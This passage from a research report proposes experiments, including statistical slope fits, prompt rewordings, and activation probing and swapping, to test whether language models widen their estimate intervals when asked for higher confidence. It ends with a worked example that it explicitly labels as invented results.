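For a normal belief, interval width is 2 × spread × multiplier. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

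log width = log(2 × spread) + log multiplier

The first term varies by question but not by level. The analysis therefore fits a straight line of log width against log multiplier, with a separate starting point for each question. The slope measures the level response. A slope of 1 is ideal for a normal belief, and 0 means no response. The fit compares each question only with itself, which avoids the flaw in the pooled correlation.

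The precision of the slope depends on how far apart the log multipliers are. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

| Requested level | Multiplier | Log multiplier | Distance from average | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.842 | −0.172 | −0.429 | 0.184 |
| 70% | 1.036 | 0.036 | −0.221 | 0.049 |
| 80% | 1.282 | 0.248 | −0.008 | 0.000 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 0.498 | 0.241 | 0.058 |
| 95% | 1.960 | 0.673 | 0.417 | 0.173 |

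The squared distances add up to 0.464. Writing d for the distance from the average, the slope for one question is:

slope = sum of (d × log width) / sum of d²

Suppose that each log width has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that widths are typically off by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction. The variance of the slope's numerator is then 0.5² × 0.464. Dividing by 0.464² gives the variance of the slope, 0.25 / 0.464 = 0.54, so its standard error is √0.54 = 0.73. A single question therefore gives almost no information about the slope. Averaging over 200 questions divides the standard error by √200, reducing it to 0.052, which is easily small enough to distinguish a slope of 0.5 from 0 or 1.

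The calculation assumes that the noise is independent and that every question has the same true slope. If the true slopes varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.063. Analysts can calculate 200 separate slopes and divide their standard deviation by √200, which accounts for both the noise and the differences in true slope.

With ten answers to each question at each level, the standard error for one question falls to 0.23, which is small enough to distinguish a model that widens every interval too little from one that widens only half of them.

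A slope below 1 can be correct. A belief spread evenly between two limits has a slope of 0.54, while one with heavy tails (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom) has a slope of about 1.4. An experiment therefore has to check coverage to tell whether a low slope is a mistake.

Coverage measured on few questions needs careful error bars. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual error bars, based on a normal approximation, shrink towards zero width as a score approaches 0% or 100%. If all 20 intervals in a test contain the truth, that method gives 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson score interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 84% to 100%.

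The slope could be calculated from answers that two groups have already collected, though neither group published it. Bahaj and colleagues' smallest set has 1,606 questions, so with the same noise the slope's standard error would be about 0.02. Qin and Andriushchenko used only three levels, from 80% to 95%, but if they asked all 1,000 of their questions at each, the standard error would be about 0.05.

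### The concept without the model's own uncertainty

Researchers can test whether a model understands confidence levels without relying on its knowledge of rivers. They describe a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and ask for the central interval at some level. The correct answer is 93.3 to 106.7 at 50% and 80.4 to 119.6 at 95%.

The closest published test runs in the opposite direction. In *What Are the Odds?*, Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues (2024) described distributions from 12 families to three models and asked for the percentile of a given value, or the probability that a value would fall between two limits. The table gives the models' average errors in percentage points. The last row was calculated for this report from the percentiles and probabilities the researchers used.

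| | Percentile | Probability of a range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 25.7 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| Always answering 50 (percentile) or 55% (probability) | 27.1 | 25.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of the two models in Bahaj and colleagues' study, did barely better on percentiles than always giving the same answer would, and worse on probabilities. This is some evidence that it lacked the concept, but the errors may also come from arithmetic or unfamiliar distributions. Paruchuri and colleagues report a percentile error of only about 2 points for the normal distribution. A single worked example from the same distribution improved results by 59% on percentiles and 70% on probabilities. The models are old, and none had to produce an interval at a requested confidence level, so that test is proposed here.

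Another way to leave out the model's own uncertainty is to have it sort someone else's intervals by confidence level. If the prompt showed five ranges for the same river, the model could just match the widest to 95%. In a better version, also proposed here, the wider intervals are the less reliable ones. Forecaster A gave wide ranges, and 12 of 20 contained the truth. Forecaster B gave narrow ranges on questions she knew well, and 19 of 20 did. The model is told that one of them was aiming for 60% and the other for 95%, and has to say which was which. B was clearly aiming for 95%, since 60% intervals would produce 19 hits in 20 only about once in 2,000 tries, but a model that goes by width will choose A.

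Bahaj and colleagues came close to this when they showed GPT-4o-mini nine of its own earlier intervals, at mixed confidence levels, attributed them to "a group of people", and asked it to pick the most likely answer. On MMLU, the ranges it picked had 66% coverage, against 68% for its ordinary answers. This doesn't test whether the model understood the confidence levels, because the intervals marked 95% had been right no more often than those marked 60%.

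### Obedience without the concept

This experiment tests whether the model can set an interval's width when told to, without needing any idea of confidence. The prompt asks for a best guess and a range that goes 8.4% either side of it. Other prompts ask for 10.4%, 12.8%, 16.4% and 19.6%, which are in the same proportions as the multipliers for the five confidence levels. If the model guesses 2,500 km for the Danube, its range should be 2,290 to 2,710 km at 8.4% and 2,010 to 2,990 km at 19.6%. A model that follows the instructions has a slope of 1. If the model fails, it can't reliably set a width, so giving intervals of the same width at every confidence level is little evidence about whether it understands confidence.

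A harder rule also uses the model's own uncertainty. The model estimates the typical error of its guess, then gives a range that extends 0.84 or 1.96 times that error on either side. It can still follow this rule without associating 1.96 with 95% confidence. Researchers should check whether the estimated error stays the same with both multipliers, because a model that tends to give the same range could keep doing so by stating a smaller error when the multiplier is larger.

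A control prompt could contain a meaningless number, such as "you are respondent 95". The slope should then be zero. If it isn't, any large number in the prompt widens the range. This report proposes all three tests.

### The concept without the usual words

"Be wrong only once in twenty" means the same as "be 95% sure". The other four levels, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, become 8, 6, 4 and 2 misses in twenty. The number falls as the interval should widen, so a model that follows the rule "larger number, wider range" will give narrower ranges at higher confidence, which is a negative slope. It could avoid this by converting the request into a percentage first, but that would show that it recognizes the two phrases as equivalent.

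Betting odds avoid both percentages and talk of being sure. The model loses £100 if the truth is outside its range and wins a smaller sum if the truth is inside. It has to give the narrowest range on which it would not expect to lose money. The prize for each level is the one that makes a bet at that level fair:

100 × (probability of a miss) / (probability of a hit)

This is £66.67 at 60%, £42.86 at 70%, £25 at 80%, £11.11 at 90% and £5.26 at 95%. Failure here is harder to interpret than failure with "once in twenty", because a model might understand the odds and still not act on them. In the penalty tests described earlier, frontier models barely changed their decisions as the penalty for wrong answers increased. Both rewordings are this report's own proposals.

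### From a range to a probability

Experimenters can also give the model a range and ask how likely it is to contain the true value. Someone whose belief about the Danube's length follows a normal distribution centred on 2,500 km, with a standard deviation of 300 km, should give a probability of 26% to the range within 100 km of that centre, 60% to the range within 250 km and 95% to the range within 600 km.

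Others have run versions of this experiment, including LifeEval, the test of ages at death described earlier. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) also removes the model's own uncertainty by giving GPT-4 a list of 20 numbers and a range, such as "below 99", and having it choose between "likely", "maybe" and "unlikely". In one example, 12 of the 20 numbers are below 99, so the right word is "maybe". The researchers also checked whether the words changed in a consistent order as the range moved, but a model could pass that check by never changing its answer, which is the fault at issue with intervals.

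In the version proposed here, the experimenter shows the model its own "95%" ranges in a new conversation, without saying where they came from, and asks how likely each is to contain the truth. If its answers average 60%, and about 60% of the ranges do contain the truth, the model can judge a range better than it can construct one. Some of Teigen and Jørgensen's participants showed this gap.

The truncated-belief theory also makes a prediction for this test. Suppose a model sees a random slice holding 65% of its belief each time. Its "95%" ranges will then contain about 62% of the full belief. When the model rates one of these ranges in a new conversation, it sees a different slice, which only partly overlaps the first. Averaged over all positions of both slices, the probability it reports would be about 79%. The model would therefore rate its 95% ranges as too narrow, but still rate them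 too highly.

### One level or all at once

To test whether the model needs other intervals to compare with, researchers could request the five confidence levels in separate prompts and in a single prompt, and compare the results. The percentile format that Renda, Ross and colleagues used is the closest published equivalent of the single prompt.

The combined prompt makes a surface rule easy to apply. A model that makes each interval a fifth wider than the last would have a slope of 0.85, because the log multipliers for these five levels are almost evenly spaced. A second combined prompt should therefore use uneven levels, such as 60%, 61%, 95% and 99%. The proper interval widens by only 2% between 60% and 61% but by 31% between 95% and 99%. A model that widens its interval by the same proportion at every step will get both steps wrong.

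### Swapping the level inside the model

These tests all use only the model's answers. With an open model, researchers can also check whether information about the requested confidence level reaches the part of the model that computes the bounds, and whether it affects that computation. The version below is this report's own proposal.

In the first part, decoding, researchers record the model's activations just before it writes the lower bound and train a probe to predict which of the five levels the prompt requested. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Success on prompts worded like the training examples proves little, since the probe may only detect that the model has read the digits "95". If the probe detects the confidence level itself, training it on "95% sure" should also let it recognise "wrong once in twenty", and it should not respond to a 95% discount.

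This experiment could follow the approach of Piskorz and colleagues, although they decoded the spread of a model's answers rather than a requested confidence level. They chose Llama-2-7B because it writes each digit as a separate token, which makes it harder to tell a number's size from its first token. Even so, before the model had written any of the number, their probe identified its order of magnitude more than 90% of the time. The width of an interval may likewise be largely determined before the first digit, so any change to the activations has to come early.

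The second part is swapping. The model receives the same question twice, once with 60% and once with 95%. Researchers copy the activations from the 95% run into the 60% run and let the model write its bounds. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues used the same method on Gemma's reported confidence. The effect can be measured as a share:

share transferred = (log swapped width − log 60% width) / (log 95% width − log 60% width)

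A share of 1 means the copied activations carried the whole effect of the confidence level, and 0 means they carried none of it. But a swap within one question might copy the finished bounds and not the level. Copying between questions tests this. If the model's spread is 300 km for the Danube and 50 km for a shorter river, its 95% intervals should be 1,176 km and 196 km wide. If the activations carry only the level, copying them from the 95% Danube prompt into the 60% prompt for the shorter river should widen that river's interval from 84 km to 196 km. If the width instead rises towards 1,176 km, the swap has copied the Danube's answer.

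The measure is undefined for the models that prompted the question, because its denominator is zero when the 60% and 95% intervals are equally wide. For these models, researchers could strengthen the pattern that the probe detects well beyond its normal level, as others did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If the interval then widens, the model has a connection between level and width that is normally too weak to affect the width. If the width doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use, or the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the network.

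### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "no concept" and "no control" are the two causes Bahaj and colleagues proposed. "Truncated belief" is Epstein and colleagues' perception tunnel, and its slopes assume a normal full belief. "Format artefact" means the model would respond properly if the request had a different form, here with several levels side by side.

| Test | No concept | No control | Truncated belief | Format artefact |
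|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own intervals, one level per prompt | Slope near 0, unless a surface rule helps | Near 0 | About 0.54 to 1 | Near 0 |
| Interval from a stated distribution | Fails on unfamiliar cases | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Sorting forecasters by their record | Goes by width or guesses | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Width as a percentage of the guess | Slope 1 | Near 0, or 1 if only confidence is affected | 1 | 1 |
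| "Wrong once in twenty" | Near 0 or negative | Near 0 | Same as for percentages | Near 0 |
| Probability of a given range | Unrelated to the chance of a hit | Follows it | Follows it, but too high | Follows it |
| All levels in one prompt | At best nested, in the wrong proportions | Near 0 | Same as for separate prompts | Near 1 |
| Decoding and swapping the level | Decodes within one wording only | Decodes across wordings, but no effect on width | Decodes, and the swap has a reduced effect | Swap works only where intervals already respond |

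For a truncated belief, the slope ranges from 0.54 for a very thin slice to 1 for the whole belief. A 65% slice, which fits FermiEval's plateau, gives a slope of 0.64 if it comes from the middle of the belief and 0.88 if it comes from one end.

"No control" could mean that a model can't set any width when instructed to, or only that it can't make its confidence follow an instruction. A model that follows the percentage-of-guess rule can set a width when instructed to, so only the second claim could be true of it.

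### A worked example with invented results

The following results are invented. No model produced them.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Own intervals, one level per prompt | Slope 0.15, standard error 0.05 |
| "Wrong once in twenty" | Slope 0.11 |
| All levels in one prompt | Slope 0.82 |
| Uneven levels in one prompt | 3% wider from 60% to 61%, and 27% wider from 95% to 99% |
| Width as a percentage of the guess | Slope 0.99 |
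| Own typical error times a given multiplier | Slope 0.95 |
| Interval from a stated distribution | 46 of 50 right |
| Wide, unreliable forecaster against narrow, reliable one | 47 of 50 right |
| Own "95%" ranges in a new conversation | Average probability 63%, and 60% contain the truth |

The slope of 0.15 rules out a truncated belief as the main cause, since that would give a slope of at least 0.54. The measured slope fits the other three explanations equally well. The forecaster test makes a missing concept unlikely, because a model that judged by width would have got nearly all of those cases wrong. The two rules show that the model can set a width on instruction and base it on its own typical error. It also gives its own ranges a 63% chance of being right, and 60% are, so it can judge its spread reasonably well.

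This leaves a model that ignores a percentage when it appears alone and uses it when several appear together. The uneven levels suggest that the model isn't just putting the ranges in order. A format artefact is the best single description. The behaviour could also be called a control failure that disappears when the model has other intervals to compare with, but then the two explanations differ mostly in name.

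The slope of 0.82 is still more than three standard errors below 1, if its standard error is also 0.05. The model may widen its intervals slightly too little, or its beliefs may have lighter tails than a normal distribution. If coverage matched all five requested levels, the second explanation would be better.

Suppose the model had got only 5 of 50 forecaster cases right, but all 50 when the forecaster with the wider ranges was also the more reliable one. It would then be judging by the width of the ranges, and its success with several confidence levels in one prompt would be much weaker evidence that it knows what those levels mean.

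### What could mislead

A model may have memorised the answer for a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, because it is a textbook case and Paruchuri and colleagues use the same numbers as an illustration. A distribution spread evenly between 50 and 150 is a better test. Its standard deviation is 28.9 and its central 95% interval is 52.5 to 147.5. A model that applies the memorised multiplier of 1.96 will answer 43.4 to 156.6, which includes impossible values. Using new material also reduces the risk of memorised answers, and Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended.

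A model that writes "100 − 1.96 × 10 = 81.4" has made a mistake in subtraction, not in its idea of confidence. To separate the two kinds of error, researchers can let the model use a calculator or have it state the multiplier separately from the bounds. If the errors disappear with the calculator, they were not evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Reversing the direction of the numbers and setting width against reliability should expose simple surface rules, but a model could still have a separate rule for each familiar phrase. To test for this, researchers should hold back some levels and wordings, such as 37% or "two misses in seven", until the prompts are final. Otherwise they may choose prompts that happen to produce the pattern they expect.

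Computing an interval from a stated distribution is easier than producing one for the Danube, because the prompt supplies the spread. A model that passes the first test and fails the second might lack a separate ability that the second requires, or it might have a single ability that is only strong enough for the easier test.

Psychologists handle this problem by looking for a *double dissociation*, in which one subject passes test A and fails test B while another does the reverse. Difficulty alone can't produce that pattern, because if B were just harder than A, nobody should pass B and fail A. Here, one model would sort the forecasters correctly but fail to set a width by the percentage rule, and another would follow the rule but wrongly sort the forecasters by width. If every model that fails one test also fails the other, or if all the failures are on the same test, difficulty remains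 a possible explanation. Researchers could then make the easier test harder, for instance with longer lists of results or rules with more steps, and see whether the gap closes.

People should take the same tests, because their results would show how hard the tasks are for someone who has been taught the concept. Wang, Reich and Horton (2017), in *Enriching Students' Conceptual Understanding of Confidence Intervals*, had statistics students give 90% intervals for ten trivia questions. Nine of the ten intervals should have contained the true answer, but on the first attempt the averages in three classes were between 3.3 and 4.5. After further practice, with the answers revealed each time, the averages were between 5.7 and 6. Wang, Reich and Horton suggest repeating the exercise at 50% and 70% to see whether 90% is a particularly hard level. That would also give a human slope to compare with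 a model's.
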